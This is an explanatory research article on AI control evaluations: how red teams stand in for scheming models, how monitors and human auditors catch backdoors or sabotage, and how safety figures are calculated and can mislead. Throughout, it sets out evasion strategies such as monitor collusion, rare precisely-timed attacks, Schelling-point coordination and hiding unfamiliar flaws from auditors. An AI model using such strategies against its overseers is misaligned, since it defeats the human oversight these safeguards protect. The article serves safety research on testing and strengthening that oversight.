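# Structural assumptions behind AI control evaluations and what follows when they fail

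## What does a control evaluation measure, and what does it assume?

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards prevent serious harm when an AI system is working against them. It belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety research that aims to get useful work out of capable AI systems without first having to prove that they pursue only the goals their developers intended. The worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues other goals while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model would behave well whenever it expected scrutiny, so good behavior in ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming. Control evaluators therefore set aside the model's actual intentions and have someone play the part of a hostile model that attacks the safeguards, then measure how often the attacks succeed.

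Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues introduced the method in *AI Control* in December 2023. They later said that work covers a case where auditing (careful and expensive review, usually by humans) is quite good and the main difficulty is rare but catastrophic failures. In other uses, the auditing itself may be the weak point.

### A coding agent and its overseers

Suppose a company has an AI agent write 10,000 changes to its software a week (the figures in this example are invented). Nearly all the changes are harmless whatever the agent's intentions, but any one of them could contain a backdoor, a hidden way into the system that someone can use later. The agent is an untrusted model, meaning that it is capable enough to be dangerous and nobody can assume its intentions are good. The company's engineers have time to read perhaps 50 changes a week carefully enough to find a well-hidden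 backdoor. So a second, weaker model reads all 10,000 and gives each a suspicion score, and the engineers audit the 50 with the highest scores. The weaker model is a trusted model, one that the evaluators are willing to assume is not scheming. The audit budget is the share of actions the company can audit, here 0.5%.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) explains the method with a similar setup, in which attackers try to get backdoors into a coding assistant's output and defenders may use a weaker model to look for suspicious outputs.

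One way to decide whether to trust the weaker model is to test its capabilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can work out that someone with opposing goals has influence over it, and that it would benefit from playing along, evading oversight or changing that party's goals. The model counts as trusted if it cannot do this reasoning even openly, and as untrusted if it can, even if it has never schemed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds that the reliability of a monitoring model needs an argument separate from the one that the safeguards hold.

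The company could be perfectly safe by rejecting every change the agent writes, so evaluators also consider usefulness, meaning how much of the intended work still gets done with the safeguards in place. The audit budget trades usefulness for safety, because most of the changes that engineers stop to read will be innocent. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) defines the audit budget as the fraction of honest work that the monitor flags. (When nearly all work is honest, this is almost the same as the fraction of all work flagged.) Balesni's group leave usefulness out when the purpose is only to argue that a system is safe.

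### From an attack to a number

A blue team of people designs and runs the safeguards, and a red team of people or models plays the adversary. Balesni and colleagues add a judge, who keeps the contest fair.

Developers first choose a threat. "The AI causes a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so Clymer and colleagues have developers break it into concrete outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) leaving the server. For the coding agent, the outcome could be a working backdoor in the released software. In the procedure that Balesni and colleagues sketch, the red team proposes an outcome, a way to measure it, and a plan of attack. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair, and the judge rules on the objection. Balesni and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this procedure extensively.

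Next, the red team replaces the agent with a red-team model that is prompted or trained to misbehave. Waiting for the real agent to attack would not work, because it may not be inclined to, and if it is scheming it will choose its own time. In the worked example from Balesni's group, the red team builds the replacement by prompting and fine-tuning the agent itself, so that the replacement has the agent's abilities. Shah and colleagues give the red team control of every untrusted model in the scenario, including the monitor if it is untrusted.

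The red-team model then works under the safeguards, in an environment where a successful attack harms nobody. Olmo's group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran attacks in LinuxArena, a collection of software environments built for such tests. They used 1,000 pairs of tasks across ten environments, each combining a legitimate main task with a harmful side task that the attacker, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to carry out covertly. Five monitor models read the full record of each run and rated it three times for suspicion, from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the average. They set the alarm threshold using records of honest work. With an audit budget of 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of honest runs exceed, and an attack that scores above it counts as detected.

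To count bad outcomes, evaluators need ground truth that the safeguards do not have. In LinuxArena, a scoring program checks whether the side task succeeded, and on average 25.5% of the attacks did. A company that had such a program for its live systems would use it as the monitor. The evaluators then know whether the monitor caught each attack and whether the attack worked, and they have to count these results jointly. Olmo and colleagues point out that an estimate can match the average success rate and the average suspicion score and still be wrong about safety if it is wrong about *which* attacks the monitor catches.

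What remains is to turn the counts into an estimate of risk. Measured safety is the evaluation's estimate of the probability that no unacceptable outcome occurs, given an adversarial model. Following earlier work on control, Olmo's group calculate it as

> measured safety = P(detected) / [P(detected) + P(undetected and successful)]

which is the probability that the safeguards catch an attack before one succeeds unnoticed. Take 100 attacks, again with invented figures. The monitor flags 40, another 15 slip through and work, and the other 45 slip through and fail. Fifteen attacks in a hundred did harm, so one might expect a safety of 85%. The formula gives 40/55, or about 73%. The 45 quiet failures drop out because they settle nothing: nobody has noticed anything and the model is free to try again. If every attempt has the same odds, the contest runs on until some attempt either sets off the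 alarm or does damage, and 40 out of 55 such attempts set off the alarm. (Writing *d* for the chance of detection and *f* for the chance of a quiet failure, the sum *d* + *fd* + *f*²*d* + … comes to the same ratio.)

Balesni's group do the arithmetic attempt by attempt, in a hypothetical case. Their agent prepares training data for other models, and the threat is that it corrupts the data. Without safeguards the attack works about half the time. The blue team begins with something like the coding company's arrangement, a weaker trusted monitor that sends the most suspicious 0.5% of outputs to human review, and the red team defeats it because the monitor misses subtle attacks. A monitor built on the same model as the agent fails as well, since the two can collude, that is, coordinate against the people overseeing them. In the third round the blue team adds probes, which are simple classifiers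 that read the agent's internal activity. The figures then run as follows:

- The automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks.
- Human reviewers see the other 99% and fail to recognise 0.5% of those, which adds 0.495%.
- So 1.495% of attacks go undetected, and half of these fail through the agent's own mistakes.

That leaves about 0.75%, which the imaginary judge accepts. Putting the same inputs into the formula of Olmo's group gives a measured safety of 99.25%, which is nearly the same result because so few attacks end as quiet failures. The halving in the last step is somewhat questionable, though, because it assumes that an attack that escapes notice is as likely to work as any other. Subtle attacks might work less often, or an attack skilful enough to evade the monitor might also be skilful enough to succeed.

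A scheming model would choose whichever strategy served it best, so the result that matters is the worst one across all the strategies the red team tries.

### Harm, given that the model schemes

None of these numbers bears on whether the model is in fact scheming. Balesni and colleagues split the overall risk into three factors:

> P(a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

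A control evaluation estimates only the last factor. If a developer put the first two together at 10% (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the 0.75% would become 0.075%. Balesni's group would not base a safety case on such a reduction, because they think the science of showing that a model will not scheme is too immature. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The group also thinks that any numerical probability from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated, and they offer the formula mostly to organize the reasoning.

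Clymer and colleagues treat the untrusted model as if it were pursuing its best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. They call this assumption conservative, meaning that if it is false, true safety is at least as high as measured safety. That seems right, because if the model means no harm, the company is better off than the evaluation suggests. They also distinguish control from inability. A model is unable to cause the harm if it could not do so in any realistic setting, even on a server with nobody watching, whereas a control argument holds only while the control measures are in place.

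Because the red-team model is instructed to attack, neither its successes nor its failures are evidence about whether the original model is misaligned. It also matters much less if the model recognises that it is being tested, which would spoil a measurement of propensity (what a model does of its own accord). Olmo and colleagues note that their evaluations measure capability, so they don't need to hide the setting from the attacker, although the attacker does have to try its hardest.

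### What evaluators take for granted

Applying a test result to a real deployment requires assumptions about the adversary, the overseers, the connections between running copies of the model, and what happens after misbehavior is caught. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and measured safety may then be too high or too low.

Evaluators assume that the red team is at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the real model would be. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) states this as two conditions: the red team's attacks must be at least as competent as the model's own would be, and the safeguards must do at least as well in deployment as they did in the test. Balesni's group know of no reliable way to demonstrate that the red team is more capable than the model, but they give reasons why it may currently be. The red team can learn from failed attacks, may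 know the company's security arrangements, and can use help from trusted models and tools that the model lacks.

Those advantages help little if the red team doesn't try hard. The model it controls must not be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, and the human red-teamers must want to find flaws even when a flaw would delay a release. The evaluation also assumes that the list of threats is complete, that the deployed model does not become much more capable than the tested one, and that nobody steals the weights, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. A separate question is whether a model built to misbehave attacks the way a real schemer would.

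The overseers in the coding example are the weaker model and the engineers. Evaluators assume that the weaker model is not scheming, that an engineer who reads a harmful change will recognise it as harmful, and that this remains as true in the eleventh month of a deployment as in the first. Calculations differ in how they treat human reviewers. In the hypothetical case above, reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that reach them. The formula from Olmo's group includes no miss rate for human reviewers, because it counts any attack above the monitor's threshold as detected. For manipulation threats, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* adds the condition that the people or AI systems who stand in for staff during the test are no harder to manipulate than the real staff.

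A deployment may involve a very large number of instances, or running copies of a model. The simplest assumption is that each instance carries nothing over from earlier tasks and has no contact with the others. Treating every attempt as having the same odds of success depends on this, because an agent's odds could change if it could record what had failed last time or learn from another copy where the auditors look. Balesni and colleagues therefore advise developers to stop instances from accumulating and sharing knowledge of the safeguards. Collusion with the monitor is a related problem. Shah and colleagues name it as a way for a control safety case to fail, and one of their remedies is to use only weaker, trusted models as monitors. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess each small subsystem alone, then look for harm that arises from several acting together. They worry most about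 failures that coincide, since a design with several monitors protects far better against one model going wrong than against all of them going wrong at once.

Control evaluations assume that catching an attack ends the threat. In an example from Balesni et al., once a reviewer confirms a malicious output, the company shuts the deployment down, discards the newly produced datasets, and investigates the ones already in use. For the estimate to hold, the company has to believe its auditors and act on what they find. Detection also has to come in time, because the formula in Olmo et al. counts every detected attack as safe, even if its side task succeeded. Some safeguards don't lead to a shutdown at all. Balesni et al. mention a design in which a trusted model temporarily takes over whenever the agent's behaviour looks suspicious, with no human audit, and point out that a scheming agent could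 then attempt sabotage many times without anyone learning of it. A developer might also use the attacks it catches for online training, updating the model or its monitor while the deployment continues. The calculations above don't cover this, because they assume that safeguards stay as they were when tested.

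## When does a false assumption make measured safety too high, and when too low?

A false assumption can make measured safety too high or too low. If the engineers in the coding example fail to recognise some of the backdoors they read, the company is less safe than the evaluators think. If the real agent is clumsier at writing backdoors than the red-team model was, the company is safer than they think. Both could be true at once, and the net error then depends on the size of each effect, which people may not have measured.

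A small model makes this easier to follow. Take a single attempt at harm, and let

- *h* be the probability that it would succeed if nobody checked it,
- *q* be the probability that it reaches an auditor, and
- *s* be the probability that the auditor recognises it as harmful.

The safeguards stop the attempt only if it reaches an auditor who then recognises it, which happens with probability *qs*. The risk per attempt is therefore

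> R = h(1 − qs)

and safety, for that one attempt, is 1 − R. Like the calculations already described, this treats every recognised attack as harmless, and it treats attacks that escape notice as no more or less likely to work than the rest. With *h* = 0.5, *q* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.995 it gives a risk of about 0.75%, the figure that Balesni's group reached in their hypothetical case.

Suppose a red team finds that a quarter of its attacks would succeed if nothing checked them, and that the monitor sends 80% of them to an auditor. The evaluators assume that auditors recognise every attack they read. The table shows how the evaluators' result changes if that assumption fails, and then if the real model is also a weaker attacker than the red team.

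| | *h* | *q* | *s* | Risk per attempt | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Auditors recognise only 60% | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 87% |
| The real model is also a weaker attacker | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.052 | 94.8% |

In the last row, the evaluators were wrong about both the auditors and the model, but measured safety was still within 0.2 percentage points of true safety because the two errors happened to nearly cancel. They cancel exactly only if *h* is about 0.096. If *h* were 0.2, true safety would be 89.6%, and if it were 0.05, true safety would be 97.4%.

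The near-match also depends on counting a single attempt. Under the formula for repeated attempts from Olmo's group, with only recognised attacks counted as detected, the three rows come to 94.1%, 78.7% and 90.2%, so the errors no longer cancel. A weaker attacker mostly has more quiet failures, and it can try again after each one.

### Which way each error points

Risk rises with *h* and falls with *q* and *s*. Measured safety is therefore too high when the evaluators set *h* too low, or *q* or *s* too high, and too low when they make the opposite mistakes.

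Assuming that auditors recognise everything is lenient, because it sets *s* to its maximum of 1, and any error by the auditors would make true safety lower than measured. Assuming that the agent knows exactly how the safeguards work is conservative, because an agent that knew less would presumably be no better at avoiding the auditors, so the true *q* should be at least as high as the one in the test. Some assumptions can make measured safety either too high or too low because they affect several quantities at once. For instance, training on caught attacks might improve the monitor and also change how the model attacks.

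The effect of an error depends on the other two quantities. Each drop of 0.1 in *s* adds 0.1 × *hq* to the risk. That is two percentage points in the example, but less than one if *h* is 0.10. When safeguards are very good, a small drop in *s* can still multiply the risk. If Balesni's hypothetical reviewers missed 5% of the attacks that reach them instead of 0.5%, the risk would rise from about 0.75% to about 3%.

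### Why strict and lenient assumptions don't average out

A bound guarantees that risk is no higher than some figure. Suppose the evaluators can defend three one-sided claims: *h* is at most 0.25, *q* is at least 0.8, and *s* is at least 0.6. Then the risk is at most 0.13, because lowering *h* or raising *q* or *s* can only reduce it. The 95% figure in the table is not a bound, because it combines a strict *h* with a lenient *s*. The true risk may be above or below 0.05, and the evaluation doesn't show which.

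Strict assumptions can make up for a lenient one, but only if they lower measured safety by more than the lenient one raises it. This can be hard to show, since evaluators often make strict assumptions because they can't measure the true values. A better repair is to replace the lenient value with a lower bound that the evaluators can support. If they can show only that auditors recognise at least half of the attacks they read, they should use *s* = 0.5 and report 85%.

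### Assuming the worst about the adversary

Control researchers often try to choose assumptions whose errors make measured safety too low rather than too high. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* (2025), Buck Shlegeris describes the adversary he usually assumes. It never stops working against the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, and has a good idea of the tasks it will meet. It can plan an attack without leaving any readable trace of its reasoning, and all its instances follow one coordinated strategy. The instances can settle on a common signal without communicating, by each picking the one it expects the others to pick (a Schelling point). The adversary can also attack at a precisely chosen rate, such as once in 10,000 tasks.

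If a safeguard holds against this adversary, it should also hold against one that lacks some of these abilities. Shlegeris doesn't think most of the risk comes from models that have all of them, because the earliest dangerous models may not be competent or coherent enough. He makes the assumptions anyway, partly because he finds it plausible that they will all be true, or nearly true, at a time when control is still useful.

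A model may know about its developer from news reports and published papers in its training data, and the developer may teach it more so that it can do its job. It can observe some safeguards directly, for example if the developer sometimes replaces its actions with another model's. For the safeguards he has in mind, Shlegeris thinks a very clever person who knows some game theory can often find a near-optimal strategy in under an hour. He is much less sure that models will be good at coordinating without communication, since he sees no obvious way for training to produce that ability.

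The abilities are also hard to test. If researchers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on tasks that need the ability and see how well it does. This works for a skill like writing backdoored code, because coding tasks are varied enough that researchers can train on some and test on others. It works less well for attacking at a rate of one in 10,000, because a neural network can represent such a rate easily, and the training would probably succeed whether or not the model could do it before. Strategy is hard to test because defeating the safeguards may take only a few insights, and once researchers have trained a model on those, they have little left to test it with.

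Assuming the model has all the abilities simplifies the evaluation, because evaluators need to measure only how often the red team's most damaging plan works. If developers could instead argue that their model is too poorly informed or too bad at coordinating to attack well, they would have many weak experiments to choose from and might pick the favourable ones, deliberately or by accident. A fixed procedure would also be easier for regulators to specify and harder for companies to game.

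Shlegeris first became interested in control largely because it offered the prospect of clear rules. He now gives this less weight because he doubts that anyone will hold AI companies to such a conservative standard. He thinks about half of control research should make these assumptions.

Shlegeris compares his approach with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". By the same reasoning, a safeguard is poor if it works only while the model doesn't know about it. Shlegeris points out that the analogy is imperfect, because a developer may have far more control over what its model learns than a government has over what its enemies learn. A control evaluation also has no exact equivalent of a key. The closest equivalent may be the particular tasks in the test,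 which the red team doesn't see in advance.

### How well the model attacks

Shlegeris makes one large exception to his conservatism by not assuming that the model is arbitrarily good at carrying out an attack. In the original control experiments, the attacking system sometimes wrote backdoors that got past every safeguard. A perfect attacker would write one every time, so a stricter evaluator might have concluded that safety was zero. The researchers instead measured how often the system wrote such a backdoor.

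Assuming a perfect attacker means setting *h* to 1 and *s* to 0, which makes the risk 100% whatever the safeguards are. Every evaluation would then lead to the same conclusion, that the developer should not deploy the model. Some people who worry about AI risk favor that conclusion for any very capable model that might be misaligned. Shlegeris thinks his less cautious position is more achievable given the politics he expects, and he limits it to models that are not vastly superhuman.

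The test rules let red-teamers study the kinds of task the model will meet, practise against the trusted monitor and calculate the best attack rate. Humans can therefore supply the plan, but the model has to adapt it to each new task and produce the attack itself.

The estimate is therefore a bound only if this measurement of attacking ability isn't too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results can vary greatly with who is on the red team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. A weak red team makes *h* too low or *q* too high, and either error overstates safety.

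The size of the test matters too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight evaluation suites with the amount of testing needed to support a claim of safety. The suites were large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. For example, if 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about three successes in the next thousand attacks.

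An evaluation can also make the model look like a better attacker than it is. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* notes that red teams may train and prompt the model in almost any way they like, which amounts to assuming that it is scheming, had its training data poisoned, and has been jailbroken, all at once. The article suggests that developers might relax some of these assumptions once their evaluations show unacceptable risk. That seems reasonable if they can defend each change separately. But if a developer relaxes the assumptions only after a bad result, that result is influencing its choice of evidence, and Shlegeris wanted fixed rules to prevent this kind of selection.

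### What the strictness costs

Some of the conservative assumptions require the adversary to be very capable. In one study by Shlegeris's collaborators, the model had to choose the best rate at which to attack, and the researchers needed a complicated numerical optimisation on graphics processors to find that rate. Shlegeris calls it "basically absurd" to think a model could do this in its head, but he knows of no equally principled alternative to assuming that the adversary picks its best strategy. With a looser assumption, researchers might also tune their safeguards to a flaw in the evaluation without noticing.

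The method also requires judgement. Someone has to decide which models count as trusted, and Shlegeris suspects that the concept won't be robust enough when control really matters. Someone also has to decide how far the red team may go in strengthening its attacks, since some techniques could make those attacks far more capable than is realistic to expect.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* draws on the writing of a long, detailed example of such a case. It describes giving up an earlier expectation that a red team, a set of safeguards and some computing power would produce "a reliable bound on risk", because every step involved so many assumptions. For instance, the test tasks may be useless if a real model would pursue its plans over periods too long to simulate. The paper predicts that safety cases will involve a fair amount of judgement, and suggests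 that control may not justify high confidence once models reach the level of top human experts.

Even a valid bound may be too loose to be useful. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser observed that American agencies assessing cancer risks tended to choose the more cautious value at each step of a calculation, and that the caution multiplies. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts who tried only two values for each of three factors got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

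Pessimistic assumptions in a control evaluation can compound. If the real model succeeds half as often as the red team did, and its attacks escape the auditors half as often, the true risk is a quarter of the measured risk. A developer might then reject an arrangement that was safe enough, or pay for safeguards it didn't need.

### Bounds and rankings

Shlegeris concedes that conservative evaluations still undervalue some safeguards. This matters because people use a safety score for more than one purpose. A developer deciding whether to deploy an agent needs an absolute figure, preferably a bound, while one choosing between two monitors needs to know which is better, and perhaps by how much. An assumption that is harmless for the deployment decision can still lead the developer to pick the wrong monitor.

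Suppose a company can use either a weaker trusted monitor, which would send 60% of attacks to an auditor, or a second copy of the agent. The copy is much better at spotting subtle attacks and would send 90% if it doesn't collude with the agent, but none if it does. Let *h* be 0.25 again, and suppose auditors recognise every attack they read.

| | Trusted monitor | Copy of the agent |
|---|---|---|
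| Safety if the copies collude | 90% | 75% |
| Safety if they don't | 90% | 97.5% |

Conservative evaluators assume collusion and report 75% safety for the copy. That figure is a valid lower bound, since true safety is 75% or better, but using it to compare monitors may rank them in the wrong order. If the copies don't collude, the company has chosen a monitor that lets through four times as much risk as the copy would.

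The company could also run both monitors and audit whatever either one flags. If they miss attacks independently, together they send 96% of attacks to an auditor, and safety is 99%. If the evaluator assumes collusion, however, the pair scores 90%, the same as the trusted monitor alone. An evaluator who looked only at this conservative score would see no benefit from adding the copy and would drop it if it cost anything to run.

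Shlegeris thinks his method undervalues some safeguards, including the use of an untrusted model as a monitor. This is easy to do, and he expects that it probably works very well when the models can't collude or aren't inclined to. He also mentions probes for signs of plotting, and searches before deployment for situations in which the model misbehaves. He proposes spending most of the effort on conservative evaluations and then using judgement to give these methods some extra weight. This rather informal adjustment brings back some of the discretion that the strict rules were meant to remove.

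Nichols and Zeckhauser had noticed the same thing in cancer regulation. They argued that risk estimates would still be useful for setting priorities if all were too high by the same factor, but the factors differ. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and regulators overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and strict control of B could increase total harm, especially if people switch to A.

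Uniform caution can also distort comparisons. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) gives an example from nuclear safety. A plant has two independent protective barriers, and an accident requires both to fail. The best estimate is that each fails once in 1,000 times, but a cautious analyst uses once in 100 for both. When engineers take one barrier out of service for maintenance, the risk rises by a factor of 1,000 on the best estimates but only 100 on the cautious ones. If maintenance takes 12 hours a year, it accounts for 58% of the annual risk on the best estimates and 12% on the cautious ones. The cautious analyst therefore overstates the total risk but understates the share that comes from maintenance.

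A lenient assumption can have the opposite effect, invalidating the bound without changing the ranking. Suppose two trusted monitors send 80% and 60% of attacks to an auditor, with *h* still at 0.25. If auditors recognise every attack they are sent, safety is 95% with the first monitor and 90% with the second. If they recognise only 60%, safety is 87% and 84%. The original figures were therefore too high to be lower bounds on safety, but the first monitor is still better, by three points instead of five.

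The ranking stays the same only because the auditors are equally good at recognising attacks with both monitors. If the better monitor's warnings were vaguer and auditors recognised 40% of the attacks it sent them, safety with it would be 83%, which is lower than with the other monitor.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In their example, attacks on either of two systems succeed half the time, and an automated judge decides whether each attack worked. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet it reports success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because it misses more of the real successes against the first and counts more failures as successes against the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore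 not enough to justify comparing two systems by their reported rates.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend choosing between options by expected risk, which weights each possible estimate by the probability that it is correct. By this measure, the copy of the agent is a better choice than the trusted monitor if the chance of collusion is below one third, and a worse one if it is above. Nobody can state that chance very precisely, but the company only has to judge whether it is above or below one third. If the company picks the copy for this reason, the figure it can defend as a bound is still 75%.

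## What if human auditors miss harmful actions?

Perfect auditing is the assumption that auditors recognise every harmful action when they review an accurate record of it. Even under this assumption, auditors can miss attacks that the monitor fails to send them or that a falsified record of the agent's activity hides.

Evaluators assume perfect auditors mainly to isolate how well the safeguards choose what to review. If auditors recognize every harmful action they review, any difference between two monitors comes from which attacks each monitor sends them, and the evaluators can run thousands of attacks without paying anyone to read them. Evaluators can also make this assumption by accident. If they use human reviewers to decide whether an attack did harm, and the safeguards rely on the same kind of reviewer, the evaluation never counts the attacks that reviewers overlook.

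If auditors miss some harmful actions, the evaluation overstates safety by *hq*(1 − *s*), using the formula R = h(1 − qs). The error is small if auditors are nearly perfect, if attacks would seldom succeed even without audits, or if few attacks reach an auditor, in which case audits prevent little harm anyway.

### Two hundred million tasks

To study auditing at scale, researchers at Redwood Research imagined a deployment in which AI systems carry out 200 million potentially dangerous tasks over six months. Each task would take a person about two hours. The developer can afford to audit one million of them, or 0.5%. At two hours per audit, this would take 1,000 person-years, or about 2,000 people auditing full-time for all six months.

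Suppose 100 of the tasks contain a harmful action and the developer picks its audits at random. Each harmful action has a 99.5% chance of not being audited, so auditors who recognise every harmful action they read have about a 39% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If they recognise only half of those they read, the chance is about 22% (1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰).

Auditing more tasks at random is impractical. An 80% chance of reviewing any particular action would take 160,000 person-years of auditing, and people could do all the work themselves in 200,000. The developer therefore needs a monitor to choose which cases to audit. Suppose the monitor gives each harmful action an 80% chance (an invented figure) of being among the million actions that auditors read. The table shows the chance of catching at least one harmful action.

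| | Perfect auditors | Auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits, 100 harmful actions | 39% | 22% |
| Random audits, one harmful action | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Monitor selects, 100 harmful actions | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Monitor selects, one harmful action | 80% | 40% |

The monitor matters far more than the auditors, which is a fair reason to study selection first. With 100 attempts and a good monitor, even mediocre auditors will almost certainly catch at least one. If one catch is enough to end the threat, assuming perfect auditing introduces little error.

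Auditors' failure to recognise harmful actions matters a lot if a single action can cause the catastrophe. Better selection of tasks to audit can't make up for this, because the chance of catching an action is never higher than the chance of recognising it. Even if auditors read all 200 million tasks, they would miss a lone attack half the time. An agent that kept attacking until someone caught it would get away with 1.5 harmful actions on average before the first catch, compared with 0.25 if auditors recognised every harmful action they read.

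The near-certainty in the third row also depends on auditors missing attacks independently of one another. Suppose instead there are two kinds of attack, and every auditor recognises the first but misses the second. The average recognition rate is still 50%, but an agent that used only the second kind would never be caught, however many times it tried.

### What reviewers find in ordinary code

Software companies already have engineers review each other's changes before accepting them, and researchers have measured how often reviewers notice security flaws. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each version contained one of two flaws, both caused by failing to check user input. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker run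 database commands by typing them into an input field. The other let users gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number.

Of the 80 developers who received the textbook flaw, 52 found it. Only 14 of the other 66 found the less familiar one. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the textbook flaw and seven found the less familiar one, but 60 of the 146 never found theirs. Some of those who missed the less familiar flaw had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

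In a second experiment, reviewers found more security flaws when they were told to focus on security. For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) put two flaws into 160 lines of code: the program wrote passwords to an error log, and it used an outdated method of scrambling them. Of the 33 developers given no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 told to focus on security, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Adding a security checklist did not help significantly further, even when the researchers tailored it to the code.

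Auditors in a control setting know that they are looking for harm, so the higher figures apply to them. The lower figures may be a better guide to routine review by colleagues, which companies also count as a safeguard. Professional auditors might do better than these volunteers, many of whom said they lacked the necessary knowledge. Two security engineers who tried the 2022 task in advance found both flaws. But the researchers were not trying to hide the flaws, and the code was short. A scheming model could choose an unfamiliar kind of flaw and place it in a much larger change. We therefore can't take a value of *s* for a control evaluation from these experiments, but they suggest that 100% is a poor default.

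### Code written by an AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who did security-related programming with an AI assistant wrote less secure code, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues on developers who trust generated code too much, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than code written by people. Both findings concern developers judging code they had requested themselves. An auditor told to assume the worst of an agent should be less trusting, but neither source measures by how much.

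*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for a colleague's approval. AI agents often wrote new code where they could have reused existing code, yet reviewers' comments on the agents' changes were more often neutral or positive than their comments on human ones. This is weak evidence about auditing, since a polite reviewer may still be thorough and redundant code isn't a backdoor.

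*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by contrast, found no clear sign that lenient reviewers at the company it studied were letting in more defective AI-written code. If they had been, the developers who submitted that code should have been busier fixing bugs afterwards. They did submit more fixes in the following week, but they also submitted more new features. The excess of fixes over features was 0.3 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper presents this result as only suggestive. It is also limited as evidence about sabotage, because a backdoor that works as intended doesn't give anyone a bug to fix.

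Whether reviewers catch harmful actions seems to depend largely on whether they can see the relevant behaviour. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watched their agents at work and relied on reviewing the finished output, which was fairly easy because they mostly gave the agents small tasks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows one operator on one platform. Trying out the software before release worked well for behaviour the operator could observe, but the clearest failures came in less visible places such as backups, automated recovery and the completeness of monitoring. Adding more reviewers and monitors helped, but the operator could not assume their reports were true.

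### Auditing a deliberate saboteur

None of these studies includes an adversary. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, added one by having a human researcher play a misaligned AI. The researcher investigated ten new AI safety questions honestly, then again with the aim of reaching a false conclusion, which produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of working time. They had the final report, the code, a log of the work and two AI-written audits, and they could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

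The auditors did little better than guessing. They gave sabotaged records a median 54% probability of sabotage and honest ones 40%. In a random pair of audits, one of each kind, the sabotaged record had the higher rating 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the result is compatible with no skill. Auditors also had five guesses at what the saboteur had done. They fully identified 17% of the individual acts of sabotage, partly identified 9% and missed 74%.

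Auditors tended to miss the same acts of sabotage. Three to six auditors reviewed each of the 33 acts, and none of them identified 16 of the acts even in part. If every act had the same 26% chance of being at least partly identified in each audit, we would expect all auditors to miss only about eight. Some acts were much harder to spot than others, so adding auditors helps less than the average recognition rate suggests. Shenoy and colleagues found that taking the better of two human audits for each act raised the average identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%, with half credit for partial answers. Even that improvement assumes that somebody can tell which of the two auditors is right.

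AI auditors did somewhat better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the acts without running any experiments, although the sample is too small to be sure that it is better than the human auditors. Thirteen of the 33 acts were not fully identified in any report, human or AI. A developer that relies on AI auditors also has to establish that it can trust them, or design the process to be safe even if they are untrustworthy.

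Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the situation that control evaluators have in mind, and its 90 minutes per audit is close to Redwood's two hours. If a rating of 54% or more counts as recognition, the auditors recognised 51% of the sabotaged records. In the earlier example, where perfect auditing gave 95% safety, a 51% recognition rate would reduce safety to about 85%.

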